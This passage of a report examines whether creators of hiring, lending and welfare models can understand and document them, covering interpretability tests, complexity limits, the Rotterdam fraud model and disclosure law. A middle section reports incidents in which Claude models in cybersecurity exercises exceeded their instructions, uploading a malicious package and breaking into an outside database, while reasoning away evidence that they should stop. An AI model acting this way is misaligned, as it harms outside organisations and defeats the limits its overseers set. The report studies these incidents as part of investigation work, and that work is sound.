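Winning without the training data is an advance, because a company that rents or downloads a model usually can't search what its supplier trained it on. But the investigators had help they would lack with an unknown fault. Earlier work had shown which layer of this model contained a feature for the biases of reward models, and the researchers trained the autoencoder at that layer. When they used a later layer, the descriptions mentioned particular biases but not reward models. The investigator also failed at least 85% of the time. A company could repeat the investigation many times, but it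 would have to work out which of the conflicting reports was correct.

### Comparing with a random network

When nobody knows the right answer, researchers can check whether a tool finds just as much in an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the models' activations, then did the same for copies whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers.

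To judge the features, researchers had another language model describe what each one seemed to respond to. The model then used that description to judge whether the words marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature, which is easier when the description fits. For the largest model tested, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The smallest random models scored worse, so this overlap may grow with the size of the network.

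The features did differ. In random networks, they tended to respond to one word or a few, whereas in the later layers of trained networks they responded to more varied text. Language is full of patterns, and a random network may pass some of them on. A feature for the word "nurse" could therefore have an accurate name without showing anything about what the network learned in training. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing trained networks with random ones, and also measuring how abstract the features are.

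The same control works for other tools. Suppose a probe predicts an applicant's gender from a hiring tool's activations with 95% accuracy, and a second probe reaches 93% on an untrained network of the same design. Most of the first probe's accuracy probably comes from names in the text, which affect the activations of any network, so the vendor would have learned almost nothing about its own tool.

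A method should also beat simpler ways of doing the same job. Orgad and colleagues complain that interpretability research lacks agreed standards of success and cite a benchmark on which prompting and further training often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did.

### An investigation of real incidents

Investigators have no known answer to check their explanation against when a fault occurs in practice, because nobody planted it. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises with fictional targets. Their instructions ruled out internet access, but a configuration error had left it available. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software.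 Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

In July, Anthropic said the models seemed to attack real systems because they believed the systems were part of the simulation. It based that explanation on the models' written reasoning and now considers it too strong. In September, it combined four methods: reading the reasoning, asking the models follow-up questions, examining their activations, and editing the record of an incident before letting the model continue from there.

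The edited records gave the clearest evidence against the first explanation. Just before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package, the researchers inserted signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, much as before. If a mistaken belief had been the main cause, these actions should have become rarer. Only an unambiguous statement that the server was live on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route.

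Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. Its reasoning already described the company as real, so the researchers predicted that more evidence of this would make no difference. As predicted, the rate at which the model acted against the company barely changed, from about 69% of runs without the extra evidence to 67% with it. A notice that access was not permitted lowered the rate to about 23%, and a firmer ban in the user's instructions lowered it to zero. The model's behaviour therefore seems to have depended more on whether it treated the attack as authorised than on whether it recognised the company as real.

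The evidence from activations was weaker. Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated at 234 steps, but at 44 of these the natural language autoencoder's descriptions suggested the surroundings were real. Anthropic considers this evidence inconclusive, partly because the descriptions can contain invented details.

The origin of the behaviour was harder to find. Anthropic concentrated on what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model argues away evidence that it should stop. Its investigators could search the training records and compare differently trained versions of the model, but they found no single root cause. Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training. Since they did not become more common, training had apparently not rewarded them directly.

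One comparison identified a likely contributor to Mythos 5's biased reasoning. When Anthropic trained Mythos 5, it left out some exercises that rewarded a model for accepting that a task was impossible. In simulated tests, Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst. A version trained with a wider range of such exercises averaged about 2.8. Anthropic now thinks leaving them out was a mistake, but still can't fully explain why Mythos 5 was worse than its other recent models.

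Few creators of decision systems will have as much access as Anthropic's investigators had. A hiring vendor that rents its model can repeat the experiments that used edited inputs, but it can't search the training records or compare differently trained versions. It should therefore be less confident in explaining where an unexpected preference came from.

### A checklist for reviewers

- Someone outside the team chose the test cases and held them back until the test. They include unusual applicants and applicants close to the cut-off.
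- The developers recorded every prediction before they ran the system. For paired changes, they named the decisions that they expected to change.
- The results state the baseline, which is the accuracy of the best simple rule. If the developers relied on an interpretability tool, the results also show what it found in a random network.
- The investigators of planted flaws did not know what the flaws were or which models had them. The results count false alarms on sound models as well as missed flaws.
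- The investigators used only the access that the creators have to the real system. Success with the full training data tells a vendor little if it can't see its supplier's data.
- The reviewer and the team fixed the threshold for failure in advance, along with the number of cases. For example, they might have agreed that the developers fail if they close less than half of the gap to perfect prediction or miss more than one planted flaw in five. A team that fails has to take the next test on new cases, because it has now seen the answers to the old ones.

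## Limits that better tools do not remove

A team may fail tests like these because its tools are poor. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, gives examples. Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting values often share fewer than half of their features. When researchers replaced parts of an 18-layer language model with a more readable substitute, the modified model's top prediction for the next piece of text matched the original's on only about half of the test passages. Better methods may improve both figures, but other obstacles would remain even with perfect tools, because they follow from mathematics or from what a model's calculation can contain. The mathematical obstacles hold only under certain assumptions.

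### Questions that take too long to answer

Suppose a lender's model has 20 yes-or-no inputs, such as whether the applicant has ever missed a payment. There are 2²⁰ possible combinations of inputs, about a million, and a computer that runs the model a million times a second can try them all in about a second. With 60 inputs there are 2⁶⁰ combinations, about 10¹⁸, and the same computer would need more than 36,000 years. Exact answers about larger models therefore require a method that doesn't try every case.

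Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, worked out when such a method can exist. They considered models with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no result:

| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that alters this result? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Do these facts guarantee the result, whatever the others are? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
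| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees the result? | Hard | Fast | Harder still |
| How many possible applicants with these facts would the model approve? | Fast | Hard | Hard |

"Fast" means some method always finds the answer in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means no such method works for every model of that type if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe. The question marked "harder still" would probably remain hard even for a computer that got instant answers to the two questions above it.

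In a linear model, a program can find the smallest change that reverses the result by ranking the inputs by how strongly each supports it, then switching them, strongest first, until the result changes. In a decision tree, it can work back from the end of each branch and note the fewest changes that lead to the opposite result. For neural networks, Barceló and colleagues showed that any vertex cover problem, which asks for the fewest points in a diagram that together touch every line, can be turned into a network whose smallest change gives the solution. A fast method for all networks would therefore solve vertex cover quickly, along with many other problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution.

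As Barceló and colleagues acknowledge, their results describe the worst case. A network can encode a difficult puzzle, but a lender's training data is unlikely to produce one that does. If a trained network depends mostly on ten of its 60 inputs, the search is much shorter. Narrower questions are also easier to answer. There are only 36,050 ways to change at most three of 60 yes-or-no inputs, so a lender can try them all. An estimate is also often good enough. A developer can estimate what share of the possible applicants with certain facts the model would approve by running it on 10,000 of them chosen at random. The result will usually be within one percentage point of the true share, although the sample will probably miss a one-in-a-million exception.

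Anyone can check a proposed change by running the model once, but it is hard to prove that no smaller change would have worked. A lender with a complex model can therefore safely tell an applicant that one fewer late payment would have got her loan approved, but it should not call this the smallest change needed unless it has tried every smaller one.

### Explanations shorter than the model

If a short explanation allowed a reader to predict every decision, it would be a complete description of the model. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, states this idea formally with Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that computes something. Let f be the model, g a simpler rule that someone offers as an explanation of it, and K the Kolmogorov complexity:

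if K(g) < K(f), then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x

If g and f agreed on every input, the program for g would also compute f. That is impossible, because this program is shorter than the shortest one that computes f.

A network with a billion parameters might compute a function that can be written on one line. In that case a short and complete explanation exists, even if nobody has found it, so the number of parameters doesn't determine how long an explanation has to be. No program can calculate the length of the shortest possible description in general, so developers usually can't tell how short an explanation of their own model could be.

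Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, add the model's performance to the argument. Unlike the impossibility theorem for SHAP and similar attributions, their result covers every type of explanation. For an input x and a correct answer y, it is roughly:

−log₂ Q(y|x) + length of the explanation ≥ C(y|x)

Q(y|x) is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, and C(y|x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces y from x. The full version also contains a constant and a small term that depends on the explanation's length. A good model gives correct answers a high probability, which makes the first term small. If the answers are also complicated, an explanation that fully specifies the model's behaviour has to be long. Suzuki and Wang conclude that developers should usually give up complete faithfulness and explain the parts of a model's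 behaviour that matter for its use.

Their inequality matters for a chatbot that writes a page about someone's life. It hardly restricts explanations of loan decisions, because a program that prints "refuse" is very short however complicated lending is. Rao's theorem does apply to a loan model, because the theorem concerns the model's decisions on all possible applicants. But Rao also shows that an explanation of the model's behaviour in a limited region can be much simpler than an explanation of the whole model. An explanation of one refusal has to be right only about that applicant and similar applicants.

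Whether an omission matters depends on whom it affects. Suppose a lender tells applicants that it refuses people whose debts exceed 45% of their income, and this summary matches the model's decisions on 9,800 of 10,000 past applicants. If the 200 exceptions are spread evenly, the summary is wrong for about 2% of any group. But if 150 of them are among the 300 recent immigrants, it is wrong for half of the immigrants and only about 0.5% of everyone else. The lender can discover this by checking who the exceptions are. It can then add a sentence about people with a short credit history, which makes the explanation longer but much more useful to those applicants.

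Developers can also make the model itself easier to explain. Rao proves that, for functions whose output changes gradually, the complexity of an accurate explanation can grow exponentially with the number of input variables but grows much more slowly with the required precision. Removing variables that add little may therefore simplify the explanation more than accepting a rougher one would.

### Several explanations that fit equally well

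Two models can be equally accurate and still decide differently about the same person. For yes-or-no decisions, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

share of disagreements = errors of model 1 + errors of model 2 − 2 × errors they share

Two models that are each 90% accurate can make different decisions about the same loan applicant. They never disagree if they make the same mistakes, but they disagree on 18% of applicants if their mistakes are independent (10% + 10% − 2 × 1%), and on 20% if their mistakes never overlap. When the models disagree about an applicant, the result depends on which one the lender happened to train or choose. The developers may be able to explain every step by which their model refused her, but they had no reason based on accuracy to prefer it to a model that would have approved her. They can at least identify these applicants by training several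 models and comparing the decisions.

The same uncertainty exists inside a single network. Suppose a welfare agency's network flags a claim if exactly one of two sources, the claimant's form and the tax records, mentions a job. The network could check whether either source mentions a job and exclude cases where both do. Or it could have one part that detects "form only" and another that detects "tax records only", and flag the claim if either part responds. Both designs flag the same claims, so the difference doesn't matter to a claimant, but it does to an engineer who wants to stop flagging people whose job appears only in the tax records. She can do this in the second design by switching off one part, but the first design has no single part that she could switch off to get the same result.

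Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network on this "one but not both" rule, which logicians call XOR. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could examine every possible circuit, meaning a part of the network that connects inputs to the output. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logical operations, such as AND and OR, that fitted the neurons' activations. They found 45,543 such readings, an average of about 536 per circuit.

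In further experiments, the median number of valid interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000 as the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five. Networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer valid interpretations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Choosing the simplest interpretation still left more than one candidate. These were all toy networks, and the number may not grow the same way in a language model. But nobody has shown that the problem disappears in larger networks, and Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

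More careful work does not necessarily produce a final explanation. Barez and colleagues describe a 2023 explanation of what small networks do when they learn certain algebraic operations. A second team argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 a third team found both incomplete. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts what the network does and helps people control it. Such an explanation is enough for many purposes, including most questions an applicant would ask. But a mechanism that fits may not be the only one, so engineers have to test a repair on the whole system in case another part does the same job.

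### Distinctions without a name

A network may sort people by a distinction that nobody has a word for. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, warn that researchers tend to find familiar concepts because they look for them. If they label a neuron "sentiment", they may overlook how it differs from what people mean by the word. This risk remains even if most neurons are readable, as Cammarata hopes, because a neuron can have one clear job that only roughly matches its label. Hewitt and colleagues suggest inventing new words rather than relying on existing ones.

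People can learn some of these concepts. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, taught itself by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for directions in its activations that corresponded to plans. They kept those that contained something absent from human games and that another AI system could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles. The researchers didn't give them any names or definitions. The table shows how often the players chose AlphaZero's move:

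| Grandmaster | Before studying the solutions | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each stage had only 12 to 16 puzzles, so the fourth player's gain amounts to one puzzle. The later puzzles may also have been easier, and there was no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions. One player found the right move for a concept at first but missed it in a later puzzle. Still, all four improved, and they could describe some of the ideas in ordinary chess language. One explained that AlphaZero had advanced a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's position. Chess players already knew this trick, but AlphaZero used it to prepare an unusual queen sacrifice.

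Doing the same with loans would be harder, because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, whereas a strong chess program can check whether a move is good. A loan officer might learn from examples to recognise the applicants a model will refuse, but this would show only that she can imitate the model. The Declaration also requires reasons that the applicant can understand, and a trained officer's impression that similar applicants look risky does not meet that requirement.

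Asking a language model to describe its own concepts works only some of the time. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught models new words for things like flattery or short answers, without changing their other parameters. They then asked the models what the words meant, and tested whether putting each description into a prompt had the same effect as the word. Some descriptions made sense, but others contained synonyms that worked only for the model. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) reports that a model gave "lack" as a synonym for a word it had learned to answer with a single sentence. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the answers were much shorter.

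Lacking a word for a concept is a less rigid limit than the mathematical ones. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that a long description in existing words may be possible for any concept. Sometimes the right word already exists. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions a small network that learned to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. It used a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern down into waves. Researchers recognised the method only after studying the network, though mathematicians had used it for two centuries.

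Much of the difficulty today also arises because current methods poorly translate a model's workings into terms people can use. Orgad and colleagues point out that a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on medically relevant features, but these methods often show her only which pixels mattered. Better tools could fix that, but they may not be enough for models that surpass human experts, which Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect to use more concepts that people lack.

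### What the calculation cannot show

Suppose a lender's model rates people with savings accounts as lower risk, and its developers understand the calculation perfectly. Savings may help borrowers keep up their payments in a bad month, or careful people may tend both to save and to repay their loans, with the account itself making no difference. Either explanation could produce the same records, and training on those records would produce the same model, so nobody can tell which explanation is true by examining the model.

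A lender can correctly tell a loan applicant that its model may approve her if she opens an account. But if having an account makes no difference to repayment, she is as likely to default as before. If many applicants follow the advice, having an account will also stop being a sign of a careful borrower. To find out whether accounts affect repayment, the lender needs evidence from outside the model, such as an experiment that offers accounts to a random half of its borrowers and compares how many in each half repay.

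Incorrect data causes a similar problem. If a collection agency has put a stranger's debt on the applicant's file, even a perfect explanation of why she was refused will include that debt as though it were hers.

Knowing how a model calculates a decision also does not settle what the model should do. Barez and colleagues note that researchers can understand the mechanism behind a model's refusals without learning what it ought to value. A lender may know exactly how much its model counts a career break against an applicant and still have to decide whether that is fair.

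### When an AI system does the interpreting

AI systems can already do much of the interpretation. For example, language models can describe features and test the descriptions on new texts, labeling far more features than people could study by hand.

The hardness results also apply to AI interpreters, because these run on computers. An AI system may still be better than people at finding the structure that makes a particular network easy to analyse. If it finds a change that would get an applicant her loan, the developers can check it by running the model. If it reports that no smaller change would work, they can ask for a proof and have a separate program check every step, though the proof may be too long to be practical.

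An AI system could also work with an explanation a million pages long. Any summary it gives the developers will again leave things out, but they can ask about any part they need, such as the treatment of recent immigrants. This is a large practical gain, but it helps less when several mechanisms fit the network equally well, because a longer list of candidates doesn't show which one to choose. And neither the AI system nor the developers can learn from the loan model alone whether savings accounts help people repay.

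Developers also have to find the interpreter's mistakes. Barez and colleagues warn that it can make the same error in every feature it describes, and that people may trust its reports too much because they look thorough. They suggest that experts review a random sample, perhaps 5% of the explanations, without knowing which ones the automatic checks have flagged. With 10,000 explanations, the experts would read 500. If a tenth of the explanations were wrong, the sample would contain about 50 wrong ones. But if the only wrong explanation were the one about career breaks, there would be a 95% chance that the sample left it out. A hiring vendor should also check every explanation that concerns a sensitive subject, and test the interpreter on features the vendor already understands.

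Even a correct report may not give the developers understanding. Sharkey and colleagues, like Barrett and colleagues, tie understanding to what people can do with it. A developer working with an AI system may be able to predict the hiring tool's decisions even if she can't predict them alone. That would not satisfy the Declaration, which requires that the creators themselves be able to understand the process.

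Reviewers can check how much the developers have learned by letting them study the AI system's report and then testing them without it. If the developers can predict the hiring tool's decisions on new applications and work out why it made a mistake, they understand something about the tool. Developers who have to ask the AI system each time are trusting it instead. That trust may be justified if its past answers were reliable, but they would know its record, not how the hiring tool reaches its decisions.

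## Recording the understanding and keeping it current

A developer who can predict a hiring tool's decisions today may work somewhere else next year, and by then the tool may run on a different language model. Even while she is there, she probably knows only part of the decision process. The people who collected the data know what a blank field means, the model's supplier knows how it trained the model, and the employer knows which applicants the tool sees. Creators can lose their understanding of a system without any obvious mistake, because nobody combines this knowledge or writes it down.

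### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine learning model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version and handed it over to the city when its contract ended in 2018, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* explains how journalists later obtained the code, the trained model and, through a mistake by the city, the training data. The version they examined had 315 input variables and 500 decision trees. The city ranked everyone by score and investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers. Investigators visited some of them at home, went through their laundry and counted their toothbrushes.

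The builders struggled to find out what their data meant. They received 44 tables about some 80,000 people, with no good description of any table, and needed time to find the officials who managed the data (Gemeente Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), the project team's draft report). Their first model predicted the results of past investigations perfectly, because the data included those results. After they removed the columns containing them, a new model linked addresses in Suriname or in Breda, another Dutch city, to recipients not being entitled to their benefits. Nobody with such an address could have got welfare from Rotterdam, so investigators had almost certainly discovered where these people really lived and corrected the files afterwards.

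The team solved this with a script called Tardis, which reconstructed what the city had known about each person just before an investigation. Anyone who retrained the model without knowing why the script existed could easily have brought the error back.

When the project ended, the team left the city a step-by-step manual for producing new lists and retraining the model, a technical description to update after each retraining, and an overview of who was responsible for what. It also left questions it had not had time to answer. For example, people who had a lot of contact with the city got higher scores, and the team did not know whether they broke the rules more often or were just more likely to get caught. High scorers in the pilot were more likely to leave welfare for a job or a course, so the model may have been picking out people who were about to stop needing benefits. The team strongly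 urged the city to investigate.

A few years later, the city could not explain some of the model's inputs. One variable recorded each recipient's language as a number, and half the people in the training data were coded 0. People with that code were more likely than average to get a high score, but the city's director of income told the journalists that the city did not know what 0 meant.

Another group of variables came from caseworkers' comments. The program turned any comment into a 1 and an empty field into a 0, so "shows desire to achieve results" had the same effect on a score as "shows no desire to achieve results". The caseworkers' manual did not mention that the model used their comments. To see the problem, a person needed to know both what the program did with a comment, as the programmers did, and what the comment meant, as the caseworkers did.

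The code also included a test for whether the model picked out people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status too often. The city's handbook for data scientists did not mention this test, and nobody ran it. The city did run similar checks, found that some groups were over-represented, and changed the variables four times before it suspended the model in 2021.

In the journalists' own tests, people who struggled with Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be among the highest-scoring 10% as people who spoke it well. Young people also scored much higher than older ones. The training data contained only 52 people under 27, whereas a representative sample would have had about 880. The city withheld the results of the investigations, so the journalists could not check whether high-scoring groups broke the rules more often. The city's own evaluation found the model 50% better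 than random selection, so it seems too harsh to call it "essentially random guessing", as one expert the journalists consulted did, but the gain is modest for such an intrusive system.

Retraining also made old explanations wrong. In the 2017 pilot, nine variables dominated the model, and nearly all of them reflected the city's own record-keeping, such as the number of appointments in the past year. Age was not among them. The city retrained the model every year, and its internal evaluations later showed that age was the most important variable, with almost three times the effect of the next one. An official who used what they had learned in 2017 to explain a 2021 score would have misled the person concerned.

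The city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, examined the model in 2021. Its report, *Gekleurde technologie*, found that nobody could trace which choices the city had made on ethical questions, that developers and users did not coordinate enough, and that the city had no complete list of its algorithms. The Dutch government told parliament that an earlier internal audit had concluded that the developers had thought carefully about how to prevent bias (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van de leden Bouchallikh en Bromet*, 2021). Both audits may be right, because developers can think carefully without leaving a record that outsiders can check.

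Gemeente Rotterdam (2021) responded with a plan that assigned responsibilities, created a job for an algorithm expert and set up an advisory board. The audit office's next report was much milder, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2*. Rotterdam was also far more open than the dozens of other authorities that the journalists approached, so its problems are better known than other cities' but not necessarily worse. The Netherlands Court of Audit found that only three of the nine Dutch government algorithms it audited met all the basic requirements, though these also cover matters such as data leaks (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022).

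### What suppliers and users know

A hiring vendor that adapts a bought language model may not know what text the supplier trained it on or what the supplier changed last month. If the supplier updates the model without changing its name, the vendor's earlier tests describe a model it no longer uses. The vendor should therefore pay for a version that the supplier will not change, where it can, and ask to be told about changes.

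The vendor can also keep a fixed set of applications and rerun them after every update. Suppose random variation alone changes the tool's decision on about 3% of applications when the vendor runs them twice, or about 15 in a set of 500. If 40 decisions change after an update, the new model almost certainly evaluates applications differently, and the vendor has to repeat its paired-change tests.

Suppliers often disclose little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores the developers of large models on how much they publish. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though the researchers had also added new questions and companies. Companies revealed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and what happens once their models are in use. IBM scored 95, so commercial developers can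 disclose much more than most do. Barrett and colleagues add that the developers of the most advanced models do not give customers a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe. Customers could use one to help argue that their own system is safe.

Suppliers may not know what their customers do with a model. In 2026, the US military used Maven, Palantir's targeting system, in its war with Iran, and Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The Next Web reported in June that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. He also said that a human makes the final decision. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blame old intelligence, ignored warnings and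 too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India.

Anthropic probably knows more than anyone else about how Claude works, but it cannot determine from that alone what happened in Minab. To find out, investigators would need the instructions and data that Claude received, its replies, and an account of what officers did with them. Palantir and the military are the most likely to have these records. A company that sells a hiring tool has the same problem on a smaller scale if employers run the tool on their own computers. Its contracts should require employers to keep logs, share samples and report when they start using the tool for a new purpose, such as choosing whom to dismiss.

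### Systems that AI helped to write

Creators may also fail to understand software they own and can read. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing reported by Infobae in October. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The figures do not measure how well Anthropic's engineers understand the results, but engineers who mostly direct and review have fewer chances to work through the details themselves.

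In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with a Python library they did not know, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a quiz straight afterwards, the programmers with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill that a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Programmers who asked it for explanations tended to score much better than those who just let it write the code, but the programmers chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious to begin with.

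A 2022 experiment by Neil Perry and colleagues suggests that people may not notice what they have missed. Participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, yet were more likely to believe their code was secure. Current models write far better code than the one in that experiment, but overconfidence may still be a problem because people have less reason to check code that is usually right.

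In a decision process, much of this code surrounds the model. Suppose an AI system writes the program that extracts ratings from the hiring tool's replies, and the program takes the last number in each reply. This works when the model replies "Rating: 4", but if it writes "4 out of 10", the program records a 10 and forwards the applicant. A reviewer can test whether the engineers understand the program by showing them a few odd replies and asking them to predict, without help from an AI system, what rating it will record for each.

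AI systems can also write the documentation, usually more thoroughly than a busy engineer would. But Barrett and colleagues warn that such documents can look coherent even if nobody understands the system. Before the vendor accepts a description of its tool, an engineer should be able to defend that description in her own words.

### What the law requires developers to state

EU and US laws do not directly require creators to understand a trained model in the strong sense, but they do require companies to make some statements that are hard to make truthfully without that understanding.

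The EU's AI Act has the most detailed list, in its Annex IV. Before companies sell a high-risk system, such as one for hiring or credit, they must prepare technical documentation, and they must keep it up to date afterwards. It has to cover:

- the system's general logic, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, including assumptions about the people concerned
- where the training data came from, and how the developers selected, labelled and cleaned them
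- how the developers used or modified models from other companies
- how accurate the system is, including for particular groups, and which unintended results they can foresee
- test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible, and changes made during the system's life

A company could try to satisfy the first item by describing the network's layers and training method, which again meets only the weak reading of "intelligible". The company would find it harder to list foreseeable failures from that description.

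These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation came into force on 27 July. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for employment and credit (National Law Review), and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products such as medical devices. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators wanted companies to have technical standards to work with first. Since August 2025, suppliers of general-purpose models have had a separate duty to tell companies that build on their models what the models can and cannot do, what type of data they were trained on, and where that data came from. Many free open models are exempt.

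Individuals in the EU already have a right to an explanation under data protection law. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. She wanted to know how the firm had assessed her. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the firm must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. The firm cannot meet this duty just by handing over an algorithm. According to the court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

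So a lender using the loan formula from the beginning of this report could not just send an applicant the equation. It could tell her that she would have got the loan with one late payment instead of two, if someone has run the model to check. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The company can only do this if it has the information, so a lender that buys its model should make sure the contract gives it access.

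In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, give an applicant who is refused credit the right to the specific principal reasons. "You did not reach the required score" does not count as one. The reasons must be factors the lender actually used, but the lender need not explain how or why they counted against the applicant.

The official commentary on Regulation B accepts several ways of choosing the principal reasons. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant did worst compared with all applicants, or compared with people who only just qualified. The result can depend on this choice, as it does with SHAP. The applicant with an income of $40,000, two late payments and half of her credit limit in use shows how. The people who only just qualified are invented here, and the numbers give how much each factor raises her z:

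| Comparison | Income | Late payments | Share of limit in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant: $60,000, 0.5 late payments, 40% of limit | +0.6 | +0.9 | +0.2 |
| Person who only just qualified: $45,000, two late payments, 36% of limit | +0.15 | 0 | +0.28 |

The letter would name late payments and income with the first comparison, but with the second it would name her credit use first and not mention late payments. Both letters are accurate, but a developer who does not know which comparison the software uses cannot explain why the letter gives the reasons it does.

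US guidance for banks has become weaker. In SR 11-7 (2011), the Federal Reserve asked banks to document a model in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it operates, its limitations and its key assumptions. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026 and notes only that documentation can help a bank keep operating and repair its models. The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank just for failing to follow it, though they can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

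The new guidance also leaves out generative AI, so it gives no specific advice to a bank that uses a language model to judge loan applications. For other models that banks buy, it recommends that they understand the design, development data and performance, though it acknowledges that the supplier may withhold code and data. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models. The agencies announced they would ask for information about banks' use of AI. The duty to give applicants reasons is unchanged, because Regulation B is binding law and the withdrawn documents were only guidance.

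### A one-page record

Rotterdam's project report ran to 64 pages, and the team wrote several other documents. Few people will read that much before they change a cut-off, and fewer will update it afterwards. A single page that points to the detailed evidence is more likely to stay correct.

The page should begin with the exact version of the system, the date, and the decision that the system helps to make, and then answer the five questions about a decision process. Every answer needs an owner, who should be a person rather than a department, because a department can stay listed after everyone who knew the answer has left. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the people who approve a system sign a personal statement that they understand it well enough for that particular decision. The owners can do the same for their answers. An owner who relies on a supplier's word should write that down,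 along with the reasons for trusting it.

The following example is for the hiring tool, with invented names and results:

**Application rating tool, version 3.2, 1 December 2026. Forwards applicants rated 7 or higher to a recruiter.**

| Question | Answer and evidence | Owner | Known gaps | Check again when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How did it come about? | Rented language model, fixed version; our own instruction; cut-off chosen after a trial on 400 past applications | Meyer | Supplier does not disclose the training text | The model, instruction or cut-off changes |
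| What general rule does it follow? | Relevant experience counts most. Engineers closed 58% of the gap to perfect prediction on 2,000 new applications | Okafor | How it treats unfamiliar universities | An employer adds a new type of job, or six months pass |
| Why did this person get this result? | Log of every instruction, application, reply and recorded rating; reruns with single changes | Lindqvist | Ratings can vary by a point between runs | An applicant complains |
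| What change would alter the result? | Paired-change tests for name, age, tone and career breaks; breaks under a year made no measurable difference | Okafor | Longer breaks and disability not yet tested | Decisions on the fixed set of 500 change more than usual |
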